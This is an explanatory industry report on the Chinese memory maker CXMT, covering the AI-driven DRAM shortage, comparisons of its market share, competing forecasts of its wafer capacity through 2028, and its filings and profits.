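# CXMT's expected near-doubling of DRAM capacity by 2028, and what it means for memory buyers

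## DRAM, the AI memory shortage and CXMT

Dynamic random-access memory, or DRAM, is the fast working memory of phones, computers and servers. It holds the data a processor is using and loses it when the power goes off, so devices use slower flash memory and disks for long-term storage. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States, known as the "Big Three", make most of the world's DRAM. The fourth-largest maker is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), from the Chinese city of Hefei. Its market share grew from less than 1% in 2023 to about 10% by mid-2026, and market researchers expect it to nearly double its production capacity by 2028.

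That expansion comes during a severe memory shortage. Companies building AI data centres are buying so much memory that phone and PC makers struggle to get enough, and pay far more for it than they did a year ago. Whether new Chinese factories would help them depends on how much memory the factories produce and who gets it first. A factory's capacity is only a rough guide to its output, and a company's market share also depends on prices.

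### From wafer to memory chip

A DRAM chip stores each bit, a one or a zero, in a cell made of a capacitor and a transistor. The capacitor holds the bit as a small electric charge, and the transistor is a switch that lets the chip read or restore the charge. The charge leaks away in a fraction of a second, so the chip must keep rewriting every cell, which is why engineers call this memory "dynamic". A 16-gigabit chip, a common size today, has about 17 billion cells and holds two gigabytes.

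Chip factories, or fabs, build the cells on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon 300 millimetres across. Machines lay down films of material, print patterns on them with light and etch away the surplus, repeating the process over hundreds of steps. The finished wafer carries about a thousand identical rectangles called dies. Testers check each die, a saw cuts the wafer apart, and a packaging plant seals the good dies into the black chips that go onto a circuit board.

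A fab's size is usually measured by the number of wafers it can process in a month. In *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, a study from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) put CXMT at about 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. Memory output also depends on yield, which is the share of dies that work, and on the process node, which is the generation of manufacturing technology. A finer node has smaller memory cells, so more bits fit on each wafer. Recent nodes include 1z, 1a and 1b, in that order. Wang and colleagues give 85–90% as the normal yield for 1z once a fab has mastered the process.

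The amount of memory a wafer produces can vary widely with yield and node, as an example with invented numbers shows. A wafer with room for 1,000 dies of two gigabytes each produces 1,200 gigabytes at a 60% yield and 1,800 at 90%. If a finer node fits 1,300 of these dies on the wafer, a 90% yield produces 2,340 gigabytes, almost twice the first figure from one wafer.

Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT shipped 9% of the world's DRAM bits in 2025. They put its share of wafer capacity that year at 13% in one passage and 11% in another. These figures imply that CXMT got roughly a fifth to a third fewer bits from each wafer than the industry average, though part of the difference may come from production lines that started up late in the year and had little time to ship anything.

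### DDR, LPDDR and HBM

Makers turn these wafers into several kinds of DRAM. DDR5 is the current standard for PCs and servers and comes on plug-in modules. The server version of the module is called an RDIMM. LPDDR5 and its faster variant, LPDDR5X, use less power and go mostly into phones and thin laptops. The industry refers to DDR and LPDDR chips together as standard, conventional or commodity DRAM.

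High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM dies, typically eight or twelve high, that sits beside an AI processor. Thousands of short connections let the processor read data from the stack much faster than it could from a module elsewhere on the board. The versions now on sale are HBM3E and the newer HBM4. Nearly all HBM comes from the Big Three. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the HBM market, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026).

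HBM and conventional DRAM such as DDR5 start from the same wafers and need much the same machines, so a maker that wants more of one in the short run has to make less of the other. Buyers cannot swap one for the other, because a phone cannot use HBM and an AI processor built for HBM cannot run on DDR5.

### How AI demand squeezes ordinary memory

In an AI server, graphics processors (GPUs) do most of the arithmetic and use HBM. Central processors (CPUs) feed them data and run everything else, using DDR5 or LPDDR5X. Demand for both kinds of memory has risen sharply, which affects laptop buyers in two ways.

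Making more HBM reduces the supply of standard DRAM because the two compete for wafers. Micron has told investors that HBM takes more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit as conventional DRAM, and that the ratio is rising, according to a June research note from S&P Global (2026). HBM dies are larger than ordinary ones, and some are lost during stacking when dies crack or bonds fail. If makers move ten of every hundred wafers from standard DRAM to HBM, the supply of standard DRAM falls by 10%. Those ten wafers then yield only a third of the bits they would otherwise have carried, so the world's total supply of memory falls by nearly 7%.

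The Big Three did shift wafers and investment in this way. Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output* names this as the main reason DDR5 is scarce and attributes the shift to HBM's higher margins. Buyers also contracted for much of the capacity early. On its December 2025 earnings call, Micron said it had already agreed on price and volume for all its 2026 HBM output.

The other, more direct route is that data centres have begun to buy ordinary memory in enormous quantities. In 2025, as cloud companies moved from training models to running them for customers, they expanded their building programmes from AI servers to include general-purpose ones. Their orders spread from HBM and the largest server modules to server modules of many sizes, according to an analysis by the market research firm TrendForce in DRAMeXchange's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026).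 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by calling on other software, then added to demand because much of their work runs on CPUs. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* describes server designs moving from one CPU for every four GPUs towards one for every GPU. Counterpoint's data, reported in *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, already show one CPU for every two GPUs.

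Each of those CPUs also comes with more memory. According to the same Counterpoint figures, Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks have 1.5 terabytes per CPU socket, nearly three times as much as the previous generation and as much as more than ninety 16-gigabyte laptops combined. The memory is LPDDR5X, the kind that phones use.

By the third quarter of 2026, the direct route was probably more important. Sales of HBM had nearly doubled in a year, but its share of all DRAM revenue fell because sales of DDR and LPDDR grew faster, according to Counterpoint figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Revenue depends on price as well as volume, so this does not prove that more wafers went to server modules. But it fits the change in margins. TechInsights found HBM selling at close to the same price as conventional DRAM while costing about three times as much to make. The profit motive that Tom's Hardware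 described had therefore reversed by the middle of the year, and a maker free to choose would earn more from a wafer of DDR5 than from one of HBM. Contracts still commit a good deal of capacity to HBM, though, and TechInsights expects HBM to pull ahead on price again later in the decade.

A swing back to DDR5 would help consumers less than they might hope, because cloud companies are first in line for DDR5 too. Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) reports TrendForce's finding that makers gave most of their additional capacity to server products in the second quarter. Cloud companies care more about getting memory than about its price, and I-Connect007, quoting TrendForce, notes that other buyers have to match their prices or lose their allocation. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash memory will take 47% of the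 big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

TrendForce now thinks phone and PC makers are nearing the limit of what they can absorb, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026), and TechRadar reports a fall of about 20% in phone and PC shipments.

Supply has been slow to respond to high prices because a fab takes years to build. The industry shipped only about 4% more bits in the third quarter, and Counterpoint does not expect the main new fabs to start production before 2028, 凤凰网 reports. Meanwhile, smaller companies have taken over business that the Big Three left. Nanya and Winbond, two Taiwanese makers of older DDR3 and DDR4 chips, each raised revenue by more than two-thirds in the second quarter. CXMT had a much larger opportunity because it could also make chips to the newer standards.

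### CXMT's origins and products

Zhu Yiming, a former Silicon Valley engineer who founded the Chinese chip designer GigaDevice, launched CXMT with Hefei's municipal government in 2016. DRAM was a hard business to enter because fabs cost billions and the Big Three had four decades of patents. Hefei's investment vehicles put up 14.4 billion of the 18 billion yuan for the first phase, according to Wang and colleagues, and stayed invested through nearly ten years of losses. CXMT made its first annual profit in 2025 and listed in Shanghai in late July 2026.

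CXMT's initial technology came from Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in January 2009. WiLAN, a Canadian patent-licensing firm, bought about 7,000 Qimonda patents and applications in 2015 through its subsidiary Polaris Innovations, which licensed a large set of them to CXMT in December 2019. CXMT's managers have also said the company obtained 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents. The most useful part of this technology was a cell design called the buried wordline, which places the transistor's gate in a trench in the silicon instead of across the surface. This cuts the area of a cell by a quarter, so a third more cells fit in the same space. CXMT therefore started with a design that all of the Big Three use today.

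But old patents expire, and Wang and colleagues give more credit to the people CXMT hired. Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had spent 24 years at Qimonda and its parent companies, came to Hefei as a consultant and could tell the engineers which parts of the Qimonda design were worth keeping. Others came from American, Korean and Taiwanese firms. Some of this recruitment has led to court cases in which Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to CXMT.

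CXMT began with DDR4 and its low-power counterpart, a generation behind the leaders. It has mass-produced DDR5 since late 2024, according to DoNews' *长鑫科技三季报* (2026), a machine-written summary of the company's results call. Tom's Hardware described DDR5 mass production as still delayed, which is hard to reconcile with that call, where CXMT attributed DDR's growing share of its sales to DDR5. The summary gives LPDDR 52% of revenue and DDR 46%. These shares almost certainly describe the first half of 2026, although the summary assigns them to the first nine months. The yuan amounts beside them imply total revenue of 150.3 billion yuan, which matches the first-half revenue reported in CCPIT's *CXMT sees rising global DRAM market share* (2026), an article from China's trade-promotion council.

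At the top of its range, CXMT now sells LPDDR5X and has started on LPDDR6. Park (2026) reports in *China's CXMT Surpasses 10% DRAM Market Share* that a new Xiaomi folding phone uses CXMT's LPDDR6. HBM is still a very small part of CXMT's business. The company's revenue from servers has overtaken its revenue from mobile devices for the first time, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26*.

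### Who has how much of the market

Counterpoint and TrendForce both rank DRAM makers every quarter. The table below compares their figures for each maker's share of DRAM revenue.

| Maker | Counterpoint, Q2 2025 | Counterpoint, Q2 2026 | TrendForce, Q2 2026 | Counterpoint, Q3 2026 | TrendForce, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 33% | 38% | 39.4% | 38% | 37.8% |
| SK Hynix | 39% | 25% | 24.9% | 29% | 28.7% |
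| Micron | 22% | 24% | 23.3% | 21% | 20.6% |
| CXMT | 4% | 10% | 9.5% | 9% | not given |

Counterpoint first estimated CXMT's market share for the second quarter of 2026 at 7%, as Chen (2026) reported in early August in *CXMT emerges as fastest-growing DRAM supplier*. A month later, Counterpoint published a figure of 10%. The later figure looks right, because TrendForce arrived at nearly the same number and CXMT's accounts imply second-quarter revenue of about $15 billion in a market that TrendForce puts at $155 billion.

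The third-quarter figure passes the same check. The Korean news report *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026) gives CXMT's revenue for the quarter as 118.7 billion yuan. That is roughly $17.7 billion, or 9% of TrendForce's total for the industry.

CXMT's share of DRAM bits is rising more slowly than its share of revenue, though figures for bits are harder to find. In 2025 it shipped 9% of bits but, by Wang and colleagues' revenue figures, earned only about 5% of the four largest makers' combined DRAM revenue, because the Big Three were selling HBM and server modules at higher prices. Then the price of standard DRAM soared, and by the first quarter of 2026 CXMT's average price per bit was only 5–10% below theirs. Much of the rise in its revenue share, from 4% to 10% within a year, must therefore come from higher prices. Guo Tao, an AI specialist quoted by CCPIT, mainly credits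 better yields, new capacity and more mature products. These improvements are real, but they would show up in CXMT's share of bits, which Wang and colleagues expect to grow much more slowly, from 9% in 2025 to 12% in 2027.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. CXMT's revenue share fell by one percentage point in the third quarter although the company reported selling more, and Counterpoint thinks the share may fall further as the Big Three ship more of their expensive HBM4.

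## Analysts' forecasts of CXMT's capacity

TechRadar's *Analysts forecast Chinese RAM surge through 2028*, published on 19 October 2026, reports a forecast that CXMT's capacity will rise from about 320,000 wafers a month in 2026 to 420,000 in 2027. It adds that the company "could double memory production" by 2028. Exactly double the 2026 figure would be 640,000 wafers a month, but "double" may be an approximation for a figure such as 600,000.

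TechRadar reported the numbers third-hand. An account on X called P Equity Research posted forecasts from Counterpoint Research and TrendForce, and the hardware news site Wccftech wrote about the post. Forecasts relayed this way tend to lose details, such as whether a figure is for the start or the end of a year, and whether it is the analysts' own estimate or the company's plan.

### Where the October numbers came from

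Two of the numbers had appeared three months earlier, on 15 July, when Counterpoint Research (2026) wrote that CXMT would expand from 320,000 wafers a month to 420,000 by 2027, with new fabs in Shanghai and Beijing and a large new cluster in Hefei. The 2028 figure must come from elsewhere, because Counterpoint wrote in the same text that CXMT aimed to double its capacity by 2030, two years later, and triple it by 2035.

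CXMT would add 100,000 wafers a month between 2026 and 2027, going from 320,000 to 420,000, and then 220,000 more within about a year to reach 640,000 in 2028. The 2028 figure more likely came from TrendForce than from an increase in Counterpoint's forecast between July and October, since P Equity Research credited both firms and Counterpoint's July text accounts for the other two figures. If so, differences in how the two firms count capacity may explain part of the larger increase in 2028.

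TrendForce and Counterpoint Research publish totals but keep the fab-by-fab schedule behind them for paying customers. TrendForce's *CXMT*, a six-page report, costs $2,000. Its public abstract attributes CXMT's growth in bit output in 2026, the fastest of any supplier, to new capacity and better yields. Counterpoint's *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 35* covers the structure of CXMT's fabs and its expansion plans, among other topics.

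TrendForce also runs a news service, so a figure on its website may come from another source. For example, in August, TrendForce's *CXMT Reportedly Eyes Second Beijing 12-inch DRAM Fab* (2026) put the combined capacity of CXMT's three fabs at about 300,000 wafers a month, a figure that came from Reuters.

The October numbers probably include wafers for HBM, because Counterpoint gives 320,000 and 420,000 as CXMT's total capacity and some of the growth comes from the Shanghai fab. MS Hwang, Counterpoint's research director, says in the firm's *CXMT's blockbuster debut in Shanghai sets stage for next test* (2026) that this fab is "geared to produce AI chips, including HBM", and that CXMT aims to start HBM production at the end of 2026. A phone or PC maker therefore cannot count all of the added wafers as ordinary memory.

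The number of wafers HBM would take is much less certain. Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026), a blog post from May, gives the highest specific figure, with CXMT moving about 60,000 wafers a month, or a fifth of its output, to HBM3, an older version of HBM. In *China largest memory manufacturer CXMT plans to allocate a large chunk*, Zuhair also expects a large allocation, but only if CXMT first makes a breakthrough in producing HBM.

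If the 60,000 figure is right, it would cancel out the 2026 capacity growth for buyers of standard DRAM. Subtracting 60,000 from 320,000 leaves 260,000, slightly less than the 265,000 that Wang and colleagues gave for CXMT's total capacity at the end of 2025. Counterpoint's product forecast allows for a shift of this size. Counterpoint expects LPDDR5 and DDR5 to approach 75% of CXMT's output as the company grows, leaving about a quarter for HBM and older chips such as DDR4.

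### What CXMT plans and what others expect

CXMT does not publish its monthly wafer capacity, according to *CXMT Deep Dive*, an investor newsletter by 404kresearch that compared a model by the Japanese bank Nomura with the company's filings. The filings give a utilisation rate, the share of capacity in use, of 95.73% for 2025, but without the total capacity this does not show how many wafers CXMT can process. The accounts of the company's expansion plan in circulation always come from third parties.

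These accounts are not fully consistent. Nomura's appendix gives CXMT's target for the end of 2026 as 300,000 wafers a month, while the bank's model uses 350,000. Borecraft also gives a target of about 300,000 for 2026. But Counterpoint put CXMT's capacity at 320,000 by July, so the company had either passed its target months early or set a newer one.

Accounts of CXMT's plans for 2030 differ even more. Counterpoint describes a plan to double capacity by then, which would bring it to about 640,000 wafers a month. Tom's Hardware reports in *China's CXMT targets 30 percent DRAM memory market share by 2030* that the company aims to supply almost a third of the market by the same year. CXMT has about a tenth of the market now and its rivals are expanding too, so doubling its capacity would leave it well short of that share.

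In the October forecast, CXMT builds faster than in its own plan, as Counterpoint describes it. This could happen, because a company that can sell everything it makes at record prices has good reason to build sooner. But Counterpoint described the plan just before CXMT's share sale, when the company had little reason to understate its ambitions.

### The other estimates

Nomura published its forecast on 27 July, the day CXMT's shares began trading. According to Liu (2026), in *CXMT projected to further soar as it narrows gap with Samsung, Micron*, the bank expects capacity to grow from 280,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 350,000 at the end of 2026 and 550,000 at the end of 2028. The total increase of 96% is also a near-doubling by 2028, but Nomura's forecast starts from a lower base than the October forecast and ends 50,000 to 90,000 wafers a month below it. Growth from Counterpoint's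 figure of 320,000 to 550,000 would be 72%.

Citrini Research, an investment research firm, gives the most optimistic forecast. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims* reports that Citrini expects CXMT to end 2026 with 350,000 wafers a month, only 25,000 fewer than Micron, and to reach 950,000 in 2030. Counterpoint says CXMT plans to triple its capacity by 2035, and Citrini expects it to reach almost exactly that level five years earlier.

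Morningstar's *An analysis of CXMT's prospects ahead of its IPO* forecasts capacity only to the end of 2026, when it estimates 325,000. Reuters, whose August report Tom's Hardware summarises, added up the capacity of individual fabs. CXMT has three, two in Hefei and one in Beijing, each with a capacity of roughly 100,000 according to unofficial reports. With the fabs under construction and another planned for Beijing, the total could exceed 600,000 once all are fully operational. Reuters did not give a year for that total, and CXMT was still in early talks about funding the planned Beijing fab.

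The table shows these estimates alongside the October forecast and a much lower one that the research firm Omdia made in February. All figures are in wafers per month.

| Forecaster | Date | Starting figure | Later figures | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint and TrendForce, via TechRadar | October 2026 | 320,000 in 2026 | 420,000 in 2027; about double the starting figure by 2028 | DRAM wafers, probably including HBM |
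| Counterpoint Research | July 2026 | 320,000 in July 2026 | 420,000 by 2027; double by 2030; triple by 2035 | Total capacity; the 2030 and 2035 figures are CXMT's aims |
| Nomura | July 2026 | 280,000 at end of 2025 | 350,000 at end of 2026; 550,000 at end of 2028 | Nominal capacity at year-end; about 400,000 effective in 2028 |
| Citrini | July 2026 | 350,000 at end of 2026 | 950,000 in 2030 | Wafer starts, added up site by site |
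| Morningstar | Before the July 2026 listing | 325,000 at end of 2026 | None | Wafer starts |
| Reuters | August 2026 | About 300,000 | Over 600,000, no date | All current and planned fabs in full operation |
| Omdia | February 2026 | 240,000 at end of 2025 | No growth in 2026 | Average monthly wafer production |

Reuters and Citrini both give a figure of 600,000, but for different sets of fabs. Reuters' figure is CXMT's capacity with every planned fab running. Citrini's is the combined capacity of CXMT and three smaller Chinese DRAM makers once fabs that are already built or nearly ready are in operation, and CXMT accounts for only 350,000 of it.

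Nomura's and Counterpoint's forecasts for 2026 and 2027 are closer than they appear in the table. Nomura expects CXMT's capacity to grow by 70,000 wafers during 2026. At a steady pace, that would put it at about 318,000 in mid-July, compared with Counterpoint's 320,000 for that month. Nomura expects capacity to rise from 350,000 to 450,000 during 2027, and Counterpoint's 420,000 falls within that range.

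Nomura, Citrini and Li (2026) all expect CXMT to reach 350,000 wafers a month. Li's forecast appears in *CXMT's US$4B IPO fuels DRAM capacity race toward 350,000 wafers a month*, an article in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES. The agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all published within a week or two of each other in July and may have relied on the same industry contacts.

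### Disagreement about the recent past

Forecasters disagree even about how much capacity CXMT already had. For the end of 2025, Wang and colleagues estimated 265,000 wafers a month, Nomura 280,000 and Borecraft about 290,000. Omdia's estimate was the lowest, with average production of 240,000 wafers a month. That figure comes from a copy, on the forum SemiWiki, of an article by the Korean news outlet Chosun Biz, which obtained Omdia's data in February 2026. Omdia took 240,000 to be the maximum and expected no growth during 2026 because restrictions on advanced equipment would hold back new lines.

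The gap is partly because Omdia counted the wafers CXMT processed, whereas the others estimated its capacity. At the utilisation rate CXMT reported for 2025, producing 240,000 wafers a month requires a capacity of about 251,000, which is not far from Wang and colleagues' figure.

The disagreement about 2026 is harder to explain. By July, Counterpoint put CXMT's capacity at 320,000, over a quarter above the level implied by Omdia's data, though Omdia expected no growth that year. Either CXMT found equipment that Omdia thought it would lack, or Counterpoint's total includes machines that were installed but not yet running. In the second case, the October forecast's 2026 starting point would overstate what CXMT could make that year.

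Older forecasts have held up better. In April 2025, DIGITIMES reported that CXMT's monthly production had risen from 100,000 wafers in early 2024 to 200,000 in the first quarter of 2025, and cited forecasts of 300,000 by 2026. The estimates from Reuters and Counterpoint for the summer of 2026 are close to that. But these forecasts looked only about a year ahead, and much of the construction must already have been under way. Forecasts for 2028 depend on fabs that have not started production.

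### How forecasters turn buildings into wafers

Citrini models capacity site by site, estimating how many wafers a month each site's cleanrooms have room for and when the equipment will arrive. For example, the Jinjiang complex of JHICC, a smaller Chinese DRAM maker, has enough cleanroom space for 120,000 wafers a month, and Citrini expects the first phase, with room for 60,000, to receive equipment by the end of 2026. The model therefore puts JHICC's capacity at 60,000 wafers a month from 2027 to 2029 and at 120,000 in 2030.

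Citrini counts CXMT's new buildings in Beijing, Hefei and Shanghai and divides the 950,000 wafers forecast for 2030 by process node. About 400,000 would be on 1a, 400,000 on 1b and 150,000 on 1c, the node after 1b. Equipping the buildings depends above all on lithography scanners, the machines that print circuit patterns on the wafer. ASML of the Netherlands and Nikon of Japan make the immersion scanners that DRAM needs, and they cannot raise production quickly.

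Citrini expects Chinese suppliers to make up the difference. In its forecast, the Shanghai company SMEE begins volume production of immersion scanners around the end of 2026, SiCarrier follows in 2028, and lithography no longer limits Chinese DRAM production after that. Tom's Hardware considers this too optimistic. Neither company had delivered a commercial immersion scanner by July, and the magazine does not expect Chinese machines to produce much DRAM before the early 2030s. If it is right, CXMT would need imported scanners for nearly all of its growth to 950,000, and a proposed US law, the MATCH Act, could cut off those imports.

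Nomura checks its forecast against cost, assuming that each additional 1,000 wafers a month of capacity costs about $100 million. At that rate, CXMT's growth from 280,000 to 550,000 wafers a month would cost $27 billion. Nomura expects the company to invest about $32 billion between 2026 and 2028, which would leave some money for upgrading older lines. Growth to 640,000 by the same date would cost $36 billion, more than the total investment Nomura expects.

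Money is probably not the main obstacle to CXMT's expansion. The company raised about $8.55 billion in its share sale, enough to add about 85,000 wafers a month of capacity if it spent everything on that, and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was roughly $17.7 billion. As long as prices stay high, CXMT could afford to build faster than Nomura assumes, but it would still have to obtain the machines, install them and get them working.

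404kresearch found several mistakes in Nomura's report, including a 2025 profit figure that was ten times too high in one passage. Nomura's industry-wide tables show factories running at more than 100% of capacity after 2027 and inventories falling below zero, neither of which can last in practice. The newsletter takes these figures as a measure of unmet demand. It also objects that Nomura assumes CXMT invests the same 72 billion yuan every year, although construction costs usually vary as projects start and finish. These problems are a good reason to treat 550,000 as a rough estimate, though they do not disprove the capacity forecast.

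### From installed capacity to usable wafers

Nomura's figure of 550,000 wafers a month is the nominal capacity of the equipment CXMT would have at the end of 2028. The bank estimates effective output for that year at about 400,000 wafers a month. The estimate assumes that the machines run almost all the time and that 75–85% of the chips work, and it allows for lines that open partway through the year.

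A short calculation gives much the same result. If capacity rises steadily from 450,000 to 550,000 during 2028, it averages 500,000 for the year, and a yield of 80% reduces this to 400,000. The same method gives about 252,000 for 2026 and 320,000 for 2027, compared with Nomura's figures of about 250,000 and 330,000, as 404kresearch reads them from the bank's charts.

These averages are more useful to memory buyers than the year-end totals. They suggest that CXMT would produce about 60% more good wafers in 2028 than in 2026. Nomura's forecast of a near-doubling compares capacity at the end of 2025 with capacity at the end of 2028. With finer process nodes, memory output could grow more than wafer output.

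The estimate is sensitive to small setbacks. 404kresearch calculates that if CXMT used only 85% of its 550,000 wafers of capacity and 70% of the chips worked, effective output would be about 327,000 wafers, roughly what Nomura expects for 2027. Ordinary start-up trouble could therefore delay CXMT's growth by a year, even if every building and machine were ready on time. *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (Chen, 2026) listed yields and equipment among the company's remaining weaknesses as recently as November.

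Outsiders are unlikely to see such trouble early. They can watch a building go up and hear about equipment orders, but only people inside the company know how many machines are running, how many dies work and which products a line makes. Others find out months later from sales figures, which also depend on prices.

### How much depends on Shanghai

Nomura tested its forecast against one setback, a delay to the Shanghai fab, which CXMT would build in two phases of 100,000 wafers a month each. Without the fab, the forecast for 2028 would fall from 550,000 wafers a month to 350,000, the same as Nomura's figure for the end of 2026. All the growth Nomura expects in 2027 and 2028 therefore appears to come from this one site.

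Nomura's revenue estimate supports this reading. The bank calculates that the delay would cut CXMT's 2028 revenue by 30%. Without Shanghai, average capacity in 2028 would also be 30% lower, at 350,000 wafers a month instead of 500,000.

Nomura's forecast depends on a tight timetable. CXMT plans to start installing equipment in Shanghai in late 2026 and begin volume production in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. The first phase would have to reach full capacity by the end of 2027 and the second by the end of 2028. If each phase came a year late, CXMT would finish 2028 with about 450,000 wafers a month, 41% more than Counterpoint's 320,000.

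Counterpoint expects growth in Beijing and Hefei as well as Shanghai, so a problem at one site would do less damage to its forecast. Having three sites doesn't protect against new export controls, though, because all the fabs need the same kinds of imported machines. 404kresearch points out that Nomura's test leaves out this wider problem. Tighter controls could also cut off some materials, as well as spare parts and servicing for the machines CXMT already uses, which would reduce output at its existing fabs.

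### Could capacity double by 2028?

The forecasts diverge after 2027. Nomura expects CXMT to have capacity for 550,000 wafers a month at the end of 2028. Counterpoint's July text and Citrini's model give no figure for that year, but a straight line between their published figures gives a rough estimate. Counterpoint's forecast rises from 420,000 at the end of 2027 to 640,000 at the end of 2030, which implies about 490,000 at the end of 2028. Citrini's rises from 350,000 at the end of 2026 to 950,000 at the end of 2030, which implies 650,000.

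The October forecast, at 600,000 to 640,000, is therefore close to Citrini's. But the straight-line estimate of Citrini's figure for 2028 is probably too high. The firm expects the shortage of lithography equipment to ease around that year, so more of the growth should come in 2029 and 2030.

CXMT's past growth also points to a lower number. It took about a year to go from 100,000 to 200,000 wafers a month and roughly 16 months more to reach 320,000, so it has added 90,000 to 100,000 a year. Counterpoint's forecast for 2027 and Nomura's for 2027 and 2028 continue at about that rate. To reach 600,000 or 640,000, CXMT would have to add 180,000 to 220,000 in 2028 alone, about twice as much as it has added in any year so far.

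CXMT could grow faster. It has far more money than it had in 2024, and Tom's Hardware describes its Shanghai fab as two to three times the size of its Hefei headquarters. Several sites could also open new lines in the same year. But even Nomura, which is not cautious about CXMT, expects Shanghai to add only 100,000 wafers a year.

Reuters' total of more than 600,000 is also in doubt because it includes the second Beijing fab, for which CXMT was still seeking funding in August 2026. That fab would have to be built, equipped and brought to full production in little more than two years to count towards capacity in 2028. CXMT seems more likely to reach 600,000 in 2029 or 2030, unless the other new sites turn out larger than Reuters assumes.

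The published evidence supports a capacity of 490,000 to 550,000 wafers a month at the end of 2028 better than it supports a full doubling. That would still be 53–72% more than in July 2026. Even the lower figure would require CXMT to keep expanding at close to its recent pace for more than two years, with machines that foreign governments may stop it from buying.

### The Korean makers' expansion

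Citrini expects CXMT's rivals to expand too, with Samsung growing from 720,000 wafers a month in 2026 to between 1.14 and 1.45 million in 2030, and SK Hynix doubling from 590,000 to 1.18 million. Together they would add between 1 and 1.3 million wafers a month, while CXMT would add 600,000 even on Citrini's generous assumptions.

Estimates of the Big Three's current capacity also differ, which affects how large CXMT's expansion looks by comparison. Morningstar puts CXMT's end-2026 capacity at about one-sixth of the three companies' combined capacity, which implies a combined total of about 1.95 million wafers a month. Citrini's figures for the three add up to less than 1.7 million and make CXMT about a fifth of their size.

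The Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank, estimates CXMT's future capacity at 500,000 to 600,000 wafers a month and expects Samsung and SK Hynix to add more than 600,000 from 2028. On those figures, which this report has only from the website AIStockWire, the two Korean companies' new capacity would exceed CXMT's total future capacity.

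## What CXMT's own filings show

The forecasts above come from outsiders. Since applying to list its shares in Shanghai, CXMT has published its own documents, including three years of audited accounts. They are the best evidence of how much money it has for new fabs, but much weaker evidence of how many wafers it can process.

### Capacity without a wafer count

CXMT's December 2025 draft prospectus has one short paragraph on production capacity. In it, CXMT reports that all its capacity is on 300-millimetre wafer lines, and that it used 85.45% of this capacity in 2022 and 94.63% in the first half of 2025. The paragraph includes no wafer count, which supports 404kresearch's reading of the filings.

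CXMT used 95.73% of its capacity in 2025, so running every machine at full capacity would have added less than 5% to that year's output. Almost all further growth has to come from new machines, better yields or finer nodes. Cao Kanyu, the chief executive, told investors in November 2026 that use of the company's three fabs had kept improving (Zhang, 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*).

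The draft prospectus gives indirect evidence of how fast CXMT has grown. The company bought over 60% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023. Dividing its spending on blank silicon wafers by its index of the price it paid for them suggests that it also bought about 59% more wafers. Both figures are consistent with DIGITIMES' report that monthly production doubled between early 2024 and early 2025. In the first half of 2025, electricity use ran 30% above the 2024 rate while wafer purchases fell by about 12%, perhaps because CXMT was using up stock. Converting the spending into a monthly number of wafers would require the actual price of a blank wafer, which CXMT doesn't disclose.

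The filings also help estimate how many wafers go to HBM, a number that is disputed. LPDDR and DDR brought in 98% of CXMT's revenue in 2025, according to prospectus figures in Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest*. After comparing their model with the filings, Wang and colleagues estimate that HBM took only about 5,000 of CXMT's 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, and they expect nearly 30,000 at the end of 2026. Their 2026 figure is about half of Borecraft's 60,000 and has a firmer basis, although an HBM line with poor yields would use more wafers than its revenue suggests.

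### From heavy losses to record profits

The table below combines figures from the draft prospectus, CXMT's July 2026 listing notice and later results, including the half-year summary, 长鑫科技 (CXMT)'s *2026 年半年度报告摘要* (2026). The profit column counts only the share belonging to CXMT's own shareholders.

| Period | Revenue, billion yuan | Net profit, billion yuan | Capacity in use |
|---|---|---|---|
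| 2022 | 8.3 | −8.3 | 85.45% |
| 2023 | 9.1 | −16.3 | 87.06% |
| 2024 | 24.2 | −7.1 | 92.46% |
| 2025 | 61.8 | 1.9 | 95.73% |
| First half of 2026 | 150.3 | 77.6 | not given |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 118.7 | about 54 | not given |

CXMT's worst year was 2023, when DRAM prices slumped. It wrote off 11.8 billion yuan of assets, nearly all of it inventory that had lost value, which was more than its revenue that year. Its accumulated losses were 36.65 billion yuan at the end of 2025. It brought in more than twice that amount in the first half of 2026.

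CXMT's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the chips, was 37.8% in 2025. It rose to 87% in the second quarter of 2026 (TrendForce, *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants*, 2026) and 89.53% in the third (陳, *長鑫存儲季度利潤540億 上市後首份業績亮眼*, 2026).

Much of CXMT's revenue growth appears to come from higher prices, so it doesn't prove that the company is expanding rapidly. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT shipped only 11% more bits in the first quarter than in the one before, while its average price rose by 57%. Gasgoo's *CXMT Unveils the Aggressive Expansion of Domestic Memory Chips*, however, takes the 719% rise in first-quarter revenue as confirmation that shipments were growing rapidly too. CXMT's margins imply that the chips it sold cost it 12 to 13 billion yuan in both the second and third quarters, although revenue rose by 19% between them.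 CXMT says that it sold more and that each chip became cheaper to make. Both could be true, but higher prices must explain much of that increase.

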